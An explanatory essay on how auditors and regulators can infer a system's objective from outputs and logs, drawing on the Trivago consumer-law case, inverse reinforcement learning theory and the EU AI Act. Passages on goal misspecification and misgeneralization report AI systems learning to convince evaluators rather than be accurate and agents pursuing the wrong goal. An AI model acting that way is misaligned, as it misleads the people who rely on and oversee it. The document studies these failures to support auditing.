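# Verifying what a deployed AI system optimises for from its outputs and logs

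## What it means to say that a system optimises for something

Companies that use software to rank, price, recommend or answer questions often tell the public what the software is for. Regulators, courts and researchers who want to check the claim usually have to start with the results the system shows, the records its operator keeps, and the way its outputs change when someone changes the inputs, because they can rarely start by examining the system's internals. A system's objective is the quantity its makers built or trained it to maximise or minimise. How much this evidence can establish about that objective is partly a technical question and partly a legal one. Consumer law, data protection law and the European Union's AI Act each attach consequences to some version of a system's purpose.

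The hotel comparison site Trivago is a convenient first example because the Federal Court of Australia publicly described how it worked in *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Trivago N.V* (2020), a case brought by the country's consumer regulator, the ACCC. In its Australian television advertisements, Trivago promised to make it easy "to find the ideal hotel for the best price". For each hotel, the site collected offers from online booking sites and showed one of them, the top offer, in large green type. Its main income was a fee, the cost per click (CPC), which a booking site owed whenever a traveller clicked on its offer, whether or not a booking followed. Each booking site set its own fee by bidding. The question is whether Trivago's choice of top offer optimised for low prices or for fees.

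### Five senses of "objective"

The answer depends on which of five things the question is about.

| Term | Meaning | On a hotel comparison site, for instance |
|---|---|---|
| Training objective | The loss or reward that developers use to adjust a model during training | Error in predicting which offers people click |
| Serving score | The number that the system in use computes to choose among options | A figure for each offer that combines price, fee and predicted clicks |
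| Effective objective | The objective that best accounts for how the system behaves in use | Whatever balance of low prices and high fees fits its actual choices |
| Launch metric | The measure by which the company decides which changes to keep | Revenue or bookings in a trial on live users |
| Declared purpose | The use, or the reason for using personal data, that the company states under a legal duty | Helping travellers compare hotel prices |

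In simple systems, the training objective and the serving score are nearly the same. *Applying Deep Learning To Airbnb Search* (2018) describes Airbnb's first neural network for search, which was trained on listings with a target value y of 1 if the guest booked the listing and 0 if not. Training minimised the squared error, the sum of (s − y)² over listings, where s is the model's output. If the site then sorts listings by s, the serving score is the same output that training fitted to y.

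A site that lives on fees has reason to add a step. Trivago computed a "composite score" for every offer and gave the top position to the highest. The inputs included the offer price, the CPC, and figures based on a quantity called gain:

gain = predicted click-through rate × CPC × priority modifier

The click-through rate is the share of people shown an offer who click on it, and the priority modifier is a number by which Trivago adjusted a booking site's bid. Take two invented offers for one room, with the modifier at 1 for both. Offer A costs $200, has a predicted click-through rate of 5% and carries a fee of $1, so its gain is 5 cents. Offer B costs $210, with a rate of 4% and a fee of $2, and its gain is 8 cents. The model that predicts the clicks might have accuracy as its only training objective, and an auditor who read only the training code would find no trace of fees. A score built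 on gain alone would still put the dearer room on top. (Trivago's score also counted the offer price directly. How much price weighed against fees is what the experts in the case disagreed about.)

The effective objective can in turn differ from the serving score, because a score ranks only the options that reach it. Trivago dropped offers whose fee fell below a minimum, so a cheap room with a low bid never appeared, however well the score treated low prices. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) use the term "behavioral objective" for something close to the effective objective. They define it as the objective that a system's behaviour appears to optimise, or more formally the one that perfect inverse reinforcement learning (inferring a reward function from observed behaviour) would recover. They caution that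 a bottle cap keeps water in a bottle without running any search for ways to do so, because a person did that searching, and that even a brick has a behavioural objective in the trivial sense that it does whatever it does. Calling fees the effective objective of a ranking therefore summarises the ranking's behaviour and implies nothing about anyone's intentions or about a goal stored in the code.

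The metrics a company uses to decide whether to launch a model are part of its own process and may appear nowhere in the model. *150 successful machine learning models* (2019), a summary of a paper from the travel agent Booking.com, says the company values a model by running a randomised trial and comparing business metrics between users who get the change and users who do not. A more accurate model often brings no business gain. *Learning to Match* (2018), also from Booking.com, gives one reason, which is that a new model can only make a difference where its output differs from the old one's, and those cases become rare as models improve. Airbnb works similarly. In *High Precision Audience Expansion via Extreme Classification in a Two-Sided Marketplace* (2026), its engineers tuned a model that picks which map areas to search, judging candidates by how precisely and completely they recovered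 the places guests had booked, and then tested the chosen model on live traffic. Precision rose by 11.01%, and the number of guests who booked without cancelling rose by 0.17%.

A company that runs hundreds of trials and keeps the changes that raise revenue is itself conducting a search, with revenue as the criterion, and the product is the result. The finished system may favour revenue even though revenue appears nowhere in its code. The clearest evidence would then be in the records of past trials.

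Declared purposes are less specific than any of these. In data protection law, "purpose" means the reason a controller gives for processing personal data. When a general-purpose system is in development and its eventual use is still unclear, the French data protection authority, CNIL (2023), asks for the type of system and its feasible functionalities. Neither the reason nor this description specifies a quantity to maximise. "Helping travellers compare hotels" is compatible with a score that rewards low prices and with one that rewards fees, so a company can state its purpose truthfully without telling a regulator what the objective is.

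### Proxies, and what happens in new conditions

Hardly any company can directly measure what it wants, so it uses a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the real aim. For example, it may use clicks as a proxy for interest, or bookings for satisfaction. A proxy fails when a system raises it without improving the real aim. The Booking.com paper lists over-optimising clicks without a matching gain in conversions as one reason why better models bring no business benefit. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats such failures as "goal misspecification" and cites an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that they were right, but did not make their answers more accurate.

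A second failure can occur even when the training objective is exactly what the developers want. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates it in CoinRun, a simple platform game. The agent starts at the left of a level, and its only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still avoided enemies and obstacles competently, but it ran to the right-hand end and generally ignored the coin. Moving right and getting the coin had earned identical rewards in every training level, and the agent had learned to move right.

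Success rates can hide this. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later experiment on the same game, an agent with the standard training still reached the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent reached it in 55.50%. Agents often reach the coin because it lies on their way. The paper attributes the small difference to the trained agent's skill at avoiding hazards, which is plausible.

The proxy need not match the reward perfectly, either. In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, the agent was rewarded for opening chests, each of which required a key. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where collecting every key made sense. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, though the extra keys were worthless.

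More varied training helps. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the result. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins scattered over the rightmost fifth of the level could find them anywhere in the level. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) instead proposes training to minimise the worst-case shortfall rather than maximise the average score. In its experiments, existing methods of this type were more robust, though they did not always find the policy the theory requires.

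This evidence comes from small artificial environments, and ranking hotels is a different task from moving through a maze. Langosco and colleagues compare their agents to ordinary prediction models that rely on unreliable features, but concede that in those models a wrong goal is harder to distinguish from incompetence. The same pattern can still arise in a hotel ranking. Suppose that during the training months the booking sites with the easiest checkout also had the lowest prices. A model trained to predict bookings could learn to rely on the names of those sites. If they later raise their prices, the model may keep placing them first, and no one could detect this from the training objective alone.

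### Objectives and intended purpose in the AI Act

European law allows for a difference between what a system optimises and its purpose. Article 3(1) of the AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy, which may adapt after deployment. The system infers from its input, "for explicit or implicit objectives", how to produce outputs (predictions, content, recommendations or decisions) that can influence physical or virtual environments. According to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), explicit objectives are goals that the developer encodes directly, such as a cost function or a cumulative reward. Implicit objectives are unstated goals that "may be deduced from the behaviour or underlying assumptions of the system", and they can arise from the training data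 or from interaction with the environment.

Explicit objectives therefore include the training objective and usually the serving score, and implicit objectives are close to the effective objective. A launch metric fits neither description well. Nobody encodes it, so its influence could only count as something deduced from behaviour.

A system's intended purpose is the use for which its provider says it is meant. Under *Recital 12*, part of the Act's preamble, a system's objectives "may be different from the intended purpose" that it has in a particular setting. The European Commission's guidelines, which do not bind the courts, give the example of a company's virtual assistant. Its objective might be to answer questions about a set of documents accurately and with few failures, while its intended purpose might be to help one department with certain tasks, which also depends on the surrounding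 workflow, the data and the instructions for use. The definition of an AI system decides only whether the Act applies, and does not make a difference between objective and purpose a breach. That difference is easier to examine where the Act requires a provider to record what a system is "designed to optimise for", as *Annex IV* does for technical documentation.

### Who can see what

Outputs are the most widely available evidence. Any user sees their own results, and a researcher or journalist with enough accounts can collect many more. Someone who can also choose the inputs, but can see nothing except the outputs, has black-box access. Cen, Fabrizio and colleagues, in *Auditing AI*, compare it to crash-testing a car without being able to inspect the components. Black-box testing shows how the whole system behaves under the conditions tried, but on a site like Trivago it would not show the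 fee attached to each offer, or the offers that a filter had removed. The DRCF, a forum of four British regulators, says in its discussion paper *Auditing algorithms* that academics and non-profit groups are particularly short of access, because companies are reluctant to cooperate and scraping data carries a legal risk.

The company's logs of inputs, options, scores, outputs and later events can fill in the missing offers and fees. Because the logs belong to the company, an auditor it hires gets only what it hands over, though a regulator or a court may be able to compel more. Even then, the logs contain only what someone decided to record. Trivago, for example, told the ACCC that it logged user sessions but not the number of users, and that it did not count clicks on the button that revealed further deals.

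Inside access covers documents, code and weights (the numbers that determine how a model or formula behaves). Cen and colleagues show why these are not interchangeable. The training procedure includes the objective function, but the same procedure can produce very different models. The same training data can produce a discriminatory hiring system or a fair one. An auditor can test behaviour directly only with the trained model, which reveals little about why the developers made their choices.

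Outsiders seldom get this material without the company's agreement. According to the DRCF, many regulators already have powers to audit algorithms in their investigations, while hired auditors complain of inconsistent documentation from their clients. Litigation can give outsiders the most access. In the Trivago case, experts for both sides worked with source code, pseudocode and data covering three dates and four cities, and gave their evidence in closed court to protect commercial secrets. The priority modifier depended heavily on a "landing page score", which Trivago had described as a measure of the quality of a booking site's page. But neither expert could examine how Trivago calculated the score, Trivago called no employee to testify, and the judge refused to accept that it worked as described.

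### Three questions

Disputes about what a system optimises for tend to mix up three questions: whether the stated objective is false, what the true objective is, and whether anyone is harmed.

It is often easiest to show that a claim about a system's objective is false, because counterexamples are enough. If a site claims that its top offer is always the cheapest, one listing with a more expensive offer on top refutes the claim, and 66.8% of listings in Trivago's data were like this. Identifying the true objective is harder, because an investigator has to rule out every other explanation that fits the same data. The Federal Court of Australia did not have to do this. Two computer scientists disagreed about whether price or fee mattered more, and Justice Moshinsky found it unnecessary to choose between their methods, because the fee was a very significant factor even on the analysis more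 favourable to Trivago.

That advantage shrinks as the claim gets vaguer. The ACCC argued that Trivago had presented its top offers as either the cheapest or more attractive in some other way, so higher prices alone could not settle the case. It helped that both experts, who had access to the algorithm, agreed that it ignored features such as free cancellation or breakfast. If a company promises only "the most relevant results", evidence could contradict very little of its claim.

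Whether a system harms its users must be shown separately from what it optimises for. In 63.1% of the Trivago listings, the top offer cost at most 1% more than the cheapest, so a traveller could be misled about how the site chose the offer and still lose very little money. Conversely, a video service may say that its feed maximises viewing time, and its logs may confirm this, while the hours spent watching harm some of its users.

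## Why behaviour alone rarely singles out one objective

Three hotel prices are enough to show why a true objective is hard to identify. Suppose a comparison site gives every offer for a room the score

score = r × commission − price

where the commission is what the site earns if a traveller clicks, both amounts are in dollars, and r is the weight on commission. (Trivago's real formula had more inputs than this.) With r = 0 the site ranks by price alone. With r = 4 it accepts a price up to $4 higher for each extra dollar of commission. An auditor knows the prices and commissions and wants to work out r.

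If the site scores each offer as r times its own income from the offer, minus the price, its choices put limits on r. It shows a $103 offer that pays it $3 rather than a $100 offer that pays it $1, so 3r − 103 must exceed r − 100, and r is above 1.5. It also shows the $100 offer rather than a $110 offer that pays it $3, so r − 100 must exceed 3r − 110, and r is below 5. The auditor might conclude that the site balances low prices against its own income.

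But a site that maximises only revenue makes the same two choices if travellers click on 10% of the offers they see at $100, 9% at $103 and 3% at $110. Its expected revenue per offer shown is the click rate times the commission, which comes to 10 cents for the $100 offer, 27 cents for the $103 offer and 9 cents for the $110 offer. The site avoids the $110 offer because few travellers would click on it, not because it gives any weight to low prices themselves.

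The auditor could test further by raising the commission on the $110 offer to $6. The revenue maximiser would then pick that offer, but so would any mix with r above 2.

| Offer shown | Offer passed over | What it implies for r | Expected revenue, shown against passed over |
|---|---|---|---|
| $103 paying $3 | $100 paying $1 | Above 1.5 | 27 cents against 10 |
| $100 paying $1 | $110 paying $3 | Below 5 | 10 cents against 9 |
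| $110 paying $6 | $100 paying $1 | Above 2 | 18 cents against 10 |

The test was still worth running, because if the site had stuck with the $100 offer, the auditor could have ruled out pure revenue and narrowed r to between 1.5 and 2. Instead, pure revenue and mixes with r between 2 and 5 both remain possible.

A test that cuts the commissions to $1.20 on the $110 offer and 30 cents on the $100 offer would separate those candidates. The revenue maximiser still shows the $110 offer, because its expected commission is 3.6 cents against 3 cents for the other. Every mix with r below 5 shows the $100 offer, because at those weights 90 cents of extra commission cannot outweigh $10 of price. If the site shows the $100 offer, pure revenue is ruled out, but the auditor has considered only two kinds of formula. A site that scores offers by a third kind, k × click rate × commission − price, would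 also have made all four choices for any k between 125 and about 1,667. Each new test can eliminate candidates that someone has thought of, but somebody can usually think of another that fits the results.

Some differences no test could find. Doubling the whole score changes no ranking, so at best the auditor learns the ratio between the weights.

### Different rewards, same behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is the general study of this problem, and its usual setting also covers systems whose choices affect what happens later. It needs a few symbols:

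- s is a state, the situation the system faces, such as a traveller's search and what the traveller has done so far.
- a is an action, such as putting a particular offer on top.
- s′ is the next state, which follows with probability T(s′|s,a).
- R(s,a,s′) is the reward for that step.
- γ, the discount factor, is a number from 0 up to 1. A reward that arrives t steps from now counts for γ^t of its value.
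- π(a|s), the policy, is the probability that the system takes action a in state s.

The system picks a policy that makes the expected discounted total of R large. The observer sees the policy and tries to recover R. A one-off choice between hotel offers is the special case γ = 0, where later rewards have no weight.

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) characterised the set of all rewards for which a given policy is optimal. That set always includes a constant reward, which amounts to having no objective, because it makes every action optimal. It also includes a reward that gives 1 for whatever the system does and 0 for anything else. Both are implausible accounts of how a site ranks hotels, but they fit any data an auditor could collect.

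Potential shaping produces rivals that look much more sensible. Take any function Φ that assigns a number to each state (0 to states where the process ends), and replace the reward by

R(s,a,s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over a whole sequence of steps, the additions cancel because the γΦ(s′) from one step offsets the −Φ(s) of the next. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, where s₀ is the starting state, which the system's actions cannot change. Every policy's total therefore shifts by the same amount, so the optimal policy stays optimal.

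For example, suppose a site receives a reward of 1 when a traveller books and nothing otherwise, with γ = 0.9. Suppose also that Φ is 0.5 for the state in which the traveller has clicked through to a booking page, and 0 elsewhere. The new reward gives 0.45 for a click and 0.5 for a booking, and subtracts 0.5 if the traveller leaves the booking page without booking. A click followed by a booking is still worth 0.45 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.9, and a click followed by nothing is still worth 0. The same behaviour is therefore optimal under both rewards, although only the new one includes a bonus for clicks. An auditor who read the code too quickly, and found the click bonus but overlooked the deduction, would draw the wrong conclusion.

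A third kind of change moves reward between the possible outcomes of one action while keeping the average the same. If 5% of travellers click on an offer, the site earns the same on average from $2 per click as from 10 cents per showing. It will make the same choices under either payment scheme until the click rate changes.

How much of this ambiguity remains depends on the data. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) works out the remaining ambiguity for several kinds of data, assuming an unlimited supply of each.

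| Data | What they leave undetermined |
|---|---|
| All the best actions in every state | Any change to the reward that keeps the same actions best |
| Choice frequencies of a system that usually, but not always, picks the better action | Potential shaping, and moving reward between outcomes of one action |
| The exact total reward of every complete sequence of events | Potential shaping with Φ at 0 in the starting states, and rewards for events that are never reached |
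| Error-free comparisons of any two stretches of events | At least the overall scale, and rewards for impossible events |
| Comparisons with random errors of a known form | Only rewards for impossible events |

Comparisons with errors are more informative than error-free ones, which show only the order of the options. In the error model Skalse and colleagues use, mistakes are more common when two options are close in value, so the error rate measures the gap between them.

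Combining two kinds of data provably reduces the ambiguity about the objective whenever each leaves open something that the other settles. But most kinds leave similar things open as long as the environment stays the same, so changing the environment is more promising.

### Randomness and a second environment

Many systems do not make the same choice every time. Suppose the hotel site picks between two offers at random, and the natural logarithm of the odds of showing one rather than the other equals the difference in their scores divided by λ, which sets how random the site is. When the alternative is a $100 offer paying $1 in commission, the site shows a $103 offer paying $3 82% of the time and a $110 offer paying $3 12% of the time. The log odds of showing the more expensive offer are therefore about 1.5 in the first pair and −2 in the second. If the score is r × commission − price, these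 must equal (2r − 3)/λ and (2r − 10)/λ. Subtracting gives 7/λ = 3.5, so λ is 2 and r is 3. If the site's choices were fixed, the same two pairs would show only that r is between 1.5 and 5. The frequencies also count against the revenue maximiser, whose two log odds would be in the ratio 17 to −1 rather than about 1.5 to −2.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study systems that are random in this way and also plan ahead. Such a system is "entropy-regularised": it maximises its expected discounted reward plus λ times the entropy of its choices, a measure of how evenly it spreads them. Write f(s,a) for the average reward of taking action a in state s. Their starting point is a negative result. Pick any function v that assigns a number to each state, and the reward

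f(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s,a) v(s′)

leads to exactly the observed policy π, where the sum runs over all next states s′. The function v turns out to be the value of being in each state, meaning the best total the system can expect from there on. Behaviour in one environment gives no information about it. A simple count explains why. With n states and k actions there are n × k unknown rewards. The frequencies in each state add up to 1, so the policy supplies only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, and n remain free.

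A choice depends on both the reward it brings now and the rewards it makes possible later, so the same choice can fit different objectives. Suppose a booking site shows a cheap room that earns $1 in commission instead of an expensive one that earns $3. The site may be optimising for low prices. Or it may be optimising only for commission, on the prediction that a pleased traveller will return and bring in $4 next month, compared with $1 if shown the expensive room. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a commission-only site shows the cheap room, because its total value is $4.60, compared with $3.90 for the expensive one. With γ = 0.5, it shows the expensive room, because the totals are $3 for the cheap room and $3.50 for the expensive one. A site with a strong enough preference for low prices shows the cheap room in both cases.

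Cao and colleagues prove this in general. If two entropy-regularised systems have the same reward but different discount factors, or face environments that respond differently to their actions, their two policies together determine the reward up to an added constant. The two settings must differ enough to separate the effects of v, a condition they call "value-distinguishing". Changes in behaviour as a known end date approaches also identify the reward up to a constant, if the reward stays the same over time and the actions have sufficiently varied effects.

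To apply the theorem, an auditor has to know γ, λ and how users respond to each action, and needs enough observations of every state to estimate the policy accurately. The system must also choose in the way the theorem assumes, and its reward must be the same in both settings. An outsider can rarely change a company's discount factor, so the company would have to run the second version itself, or the auditor would have to find a setting that already differs, such as a market where travellers behave differently. Cao and colleagues warn that small errors in the estimated frequencies become large errors in the reward unless the system of equations is well-conditioned, so a small difference between the settings is not enough in practice.

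Many ranking systems are easier to audit in one respect, because they score each search separately and do not plan. Not planning means γ = 0, so the last term of the formula disappears and v(s) adds the same amount to every offer in a search. The frequencies then determine the differences in reward between offers, except for their overall scale if λ is unknown. But the auditor needs evidence beyond behaviour in a single environment to know that the system does not plan.

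### Aims and errors

All of this assumes that the system is good at pursuing its objective, or at least that its errors follow a known pattern. A company under investigation may dispute this by saying that it ranks by price and that the $103 offer came out on top because one booking site's prices arrived late. A system that aims for low prices but uses late data can produce the same results as one that aims for commission and makes no errors.

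*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward. The paper describes an agent by a reward R and a planner p, a rule that turns any reward into a policy, so that p(R) = π. The planner contains all the agent's skill and all its mistakes. For any policy and any reward, some planner produces that policy from that reward. The paper is about inferring human preferences, but the argument does not depend on the agent being human. Watching the agent in more environments helped Cao and colleagues, but it does not help here, because a planner can be wrong in every environment.

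The natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. "The site wants commission" sounds simpler than "the site wants low prices and has a fault that happens to favour high commissions". Armstrong and Mindermann argue that simplicity cannot do this work. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any explanation has to reproduce the policy, so none can be much shorter than a program for the policy itself. Now take three absurd explanations:

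- The reward is zero everywhere, and the planner outputs π regardless of the reward.
- The reward is 1 for doing what π does and 0 otherwise, and the planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The reward is −1 for doing what π does and 0 otherwise, and the planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Each of these explanations needs only a few lines on top of a program for π, so each is about as short as an explanation can be. The explanation that people would find reasonable, with real aims and recognisable mistakes, is longer. It also has a counterpart of nearly the same length that reverses both the reward and the planner. For example, an agent that competently seeks low prices behaves just like one that seeks high prices and always does the opposite of what would achieve them.

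The proof is looser than this may suggest, because the length of a program depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann admit that their claim is false in a contrived language, and that nobody has settled what counts as a reasonable language. Still, they seem right that an observer cannot separate aims from errors without assumptions about the planner or the reward that do not come from the observations.

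An auditor can often learn how software turns its objective into actions (its planner), because the people who built it left code, documents and test results. If the code sorts offers by score and shows the highest, the auditor knows that part of the planner and can rule out a site that always does the opposite of what it aims at. If the logs record which price the system had when it ranked an offer, the auditor can check whether that price was out of date. Such evidence is useful for a ranking formula or a pricing rule, but less so for a large learned model, whose planner nobody wrote. Langosco and colleagues judged that their game-playing agent had learned the wrong goal because it avoided obstacles so well on its way past the coin. They still had to assume that an agent so skilled would have reached the coin if it had been seeking it. Knowledge of how a system was built is also evidence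 beyond its behaviour, so using it is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, which concerns behaviour alone.

### When the model of behaviour is slightly wrong

An auditor's assumptions will usually be slightly wrong. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that how much this matters depends greatly on the kind of mistake.

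An observer who misjudges λ, which describes how random the system is, gets the scale of the reward wrong but still ranks all policies correctly. In the hotel example, someone who took λ to be 4 instead of 2 would double every difference in score but leave the ratio between the weights unchanged. Assuming that the system is perfectly optimal is much riskier, since Skalse and Abate prove that inferences based on this assumption are not robust to any deviation from it.

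Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means they rank all policies identically. For the standard models of behaviour, any error in the assumed discount factor or in the assumed model of how the environment responds, however small, removes any guarantee of a distance below 0.5, which they describe as very large.

Potential shaping explains how a tiny error in the discount factor γ can greatly distort the inferred reward. Suppose the observer assumes γ = 0.90 when the true value is 0.91. The inferred reward may include a shaping term 0.90Φ(s′) − Φ(s), which would be harmless if 0.90 were correct. With the true value, the harmless term is 0.91Φ(s′) − Φ(s), so the inferred reward contains an unwanted −0.01Φ(s′). The data don't limit the size of Φ. If Φ is 1,000 in some state, the error on entering that state is −10, enough to outweigh a $1 commission.

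These are worst cases. An inference method that favours small rewards might never pick such an extreme Φ. Skalse and Abate also prove that tiny errors in the observed policy can mislead the observer badly, but they note that the proof relies on rewards very close to zero, which are unlikely in practice. They cite 2021 experiments by Chan and colleagues, who found that wrong models of behaviour can cause large errors but that better models reduce them. A slightly flawed audit may therefore still be useful, but having a nearly correct model of the system is not by itself a reason to trust the objective an auditor infers.

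In the hotel example, the case for the revenue maximiser depended on a click rate of 3% at $110. If the auditor believes the rate is 4%, the $110 offer paying $3 would appear to bring in 12 cents, more than the 10 cents from the $100 offer, and the auditor would expect a revenue maximiser to show it. Because the site showed the $100 offer, the auditor wrongly concludes that it isn't maximising revenue.

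The form of discounting matters too. The usual theory assumes exponential discounting, which multiplies rewards by γ for each step of delay, but a company might count all revenue within 30 days equally and ignore anything later. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) covers such cutoffs along with hyperbolic discounting, which psychologists often attribute to people. In the simplest hyperbolic version, a reward t steps away counts for 1/(1 + t) of its value. An agent that discounts this way can make a plan and later abandon it. In an example from the paper, joining a gym has a reward of −1, exercising −16, and the benefit afterwards 30. Viewed from the start, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so the agent joins. Once it has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so it goes home. Skalse and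 Abate find that under any non-exponential discounting, behaviour generally does not contain enough information to identify even the correct optimal policy, let alone the reward.

### What an auditor can still conclude

An auditor seldom needs the whole reward function. Skalse and colleagues point out that ambiguity does no harm when every reward that fits the data gives the same answer to the auditor's question. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, build a method on this idea. They define the "feasible set" as the rewards that fit all the available evidence, and choose the answer whose worst error over that set is smallest, rather than relying on one reward from it.

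The method is well suited to ruling out a claimed objective. If the company says that it ranks by price alone, r has to be 0, but the first result in the table requires r to be above 1.5. The company can still say that the system made an error, but the auditor can calculate how large the error must have been. Lazzati and Metelli allow for systems that fall short of the optimum by up to some amount t. A site that ranked by price and showed the $110 offer over the $100 offer fell short by $10. If the company says its errors never exceed $1, its claim to rank by price alone fails. With the same $1 tolerance, the three results in the table place r between 1.8 and 5.5 instead of between 2 and 5, so allowing for small errors reduces precision only slightly.

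Bounds on a weight are useful even without an exact figure. If r, the weight on commission, lies between 2 and 5, an extra $2 of commission can rank an offer above one that is $4 cheaper, and perhaps above one that is nearly $10 cheaper. A regulator who needs a single figure for r could use 3.5, which would be off by at most 1.5. These numbers assume that the score is r × commission − price, which the auditor has to establish by other means. The auditor can still report, without assuming any formula, that the site showed a room costing $10 more when that room paid $5 more in commission.

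Prediction works well close to the tested conditions. If the site has to choose between a $104 room paying $4 and a $100 room paying $1, it will show the $104 room under every mix with r between 2 and 5. It will also do so under the revenue maximiser, provided that travellers click on a $104 offer at least as often as on a $110 one. The auditor can therefore predict the result without knowing which objective is the true one. If the choice is between a $160 room paying $20 and the same $100 room, the result depends on r, because only mixes with r above about 3.2 lead the site to show the $160 room.

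"Close" has to cover how people respond as well as what the site offers them. For systems that are random in the way described above, Skalse and Abate prove that all rewards consistent with the behaviour rank every policy identically, as long as the model of behaviour is correct and the environment stays the same. The guarantee no longer holds if the environment changes. For example, the site described earlier earns either $2 for each click or 10 cents for each showing, at a click rate of 5%. If it also has a second offer worth 6 cents a showing, it prefers the first offer under both rewards. If the click rate on the first offer then falls to 1%, the site switches to the second offer if it is paid by the click, but keeps the first if it is paid by the showing. An auditor who tested the site in the spring would need to test it again once summer travellers began clicking differently.

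## What logs can show: the Trivago litigation

The two computer scientists in the Trivago case had far more information than an auditor who sees only prices, fees and results. They knew which inputs went into the score, and Trivago gave them records of real offers, including offers that no traveller saw. They still disagreed about whether price or fee mattered more, and the Federal Court of Australia described their reasoning in enough detail to show why.

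Victor Bajanov, of the analytics firm Quantium, gave evidence for the ACCC, and David Parkes, a Harvard professor, for Trivago. Both used Trivago's data for four Australian capital cities on 9 December 2017, 3 January 2018 and 5 April 2018. *The Deceptive Algorithm in Court* (SCL, 2020), by the lawyer Peter Leonard, describes the key evidence as the results of test queries, but the judgment's main figures come from the data Trivago supplied. A test query would have returned only what the site displayed, without the fees.

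### How Trivago scored an offer

The experts agreed that twelve raw inputs went into Trivago's composite score:

- three that belong to the offer: its price, its CPC bid and the priority modifier applied to that bid;
- three that describe the hotel: its position in the search results, its average past price and its past click-through rate;
- six that describe the competing offers for the same hotel: the lowest and highest price, the lowest and highest adjusted bid, and the lowest and highest gain (Trivago's estimated revenue from showing an offer).

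Some of these inputs can change an offer's score without changing which offer wins. A hotel's position in the search results is the same for all the offers at that hotel, so it cannot by itself favour one booking site over another. It might still raise all the offers' scores together or alter how much price counts.

### Two methods, opposite rankings

Bajanov therefore asked separately what affects an offer's score and what gets an offer to the top. He compared this to a 100-metre race. Age might explain much of the difference in running times across a whole group, but it would explain less about who wins, because most of the group are too slow to have any chance.

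Trivago had not yet given Bajanov some of its weights, so he reverse-engineered the algorithm to find which inputs most affected the score. Price had the most influence in both December and January, followed by the CPC. The hotel's position came third in January, which illustrates his point about scores and winners. Parkes later did a similar analysis with Trivago's own weights. The experts agreed that, for those two dates, price had the largest effect on the score with either set of weights. Bajanov's reconstruction had correctly identified the most influential input, although he also had the source code.

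Bajanov fitted a gradient boosting model to the recorded outcomes to find what gets an offer to the top. This type of model adds up the predictions of many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. An input's relative importance usually measures how much using it improves the trees' predictions. By this measure, the CPC mattered most on all three dates, and price hardly mattered.

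Parkes instead took the known algorithm, varied its inputs around the recorded offers, and measured how the changes affected which offer won. Price had the largest effect on all three dates.

| Input | Importance in Bajanov's model of outcomes | Importance when Parkes varied the inputs |
|---|---|---|
| CPC | 52.9–59.2% | 33.8–44.8% |
| Offer price | 0.7–1.0% | 45.5–60.0% |
| Priority modifier | 8.7–18.3% | 4.0–13.3% |

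Parkes called Bajanov's use of the boosting model "critically flawed". In his view, Trivago's score penalised high prices so strongly that a booking site had to price close to its rivals to have a serious chance of the top position. The CPC then acted as a tiebreaker among offers at similar prices. A model fitted to the outcomes would therefore reveal the effect of the CPC but not that of the price penalty, which had already brought the prices together.

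He illustrated this with apartments in his neighbourhood in Cambridge. An apartment that costs more than the going rate gets no visitors, so the apartments that people consider all cost about the same but differ in natural light and in how walkable the area is. Bajanov's analysis of such a market would suggest that light matters much more than price, even though prices are similar because price matters so much.

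### Why both methods could be right

In their joint report, the experts agreed that each method was valid for its own question, and neither disputed the other's calculations. Bajanov had measured observational importance, which is how much differences in each input explain the outcomes on those three dates. Parkes had measured interventional importance, which is how much the outcomes would change if someone changed the input.

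A small example shows how the two can differ. Suppose a booking site's score is three times its fee minus its price, in dollars. In every listing, two sites offer the same room for $200. One pays a $2 fee and always beats the other, which pays $1. A model fitted to these results would attribute all the importance to the fee and none to price, because price never varies. But the winner would lose the top position if it raised its price by 5%, to $210, and would keep that position if it cut its fee by 5%, to $1.90, so price now seems to matter more.

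That result depends on the size of the changes. The winning offer would still win if its price rose 1%, to $202, but not if its fee fell 60%, to 80 cents. An auditor who considered only changes of those sizes would conclude that the fee matters more. So a claim such as "price has 50% of the importance" depends on more than the formula. With Bajanov's method it also depends on which offers were in the data, and with Parkes's method on which changes the analyst tries.

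Neither method shows what would happen if Trivago stopped counting fees. Booking sites would probably change their prices as well as their bids, and three days of records under the existing rules cannot show how. Parkes's account of how competition had brought prices together is plausible, but varying the algorithm's inputs does not test how booking sites respond to the algorithm.

Which method is more useful depends on the claim. If a company says its formula rewards low prices, Parkes's method tests that directly. If it says the top offer is there because it is cheap, the differences between the offers travellers actually saw are more relevant. Justice Moshinsky thought the answers to both questions could help him decide whether Trivago had misled people.

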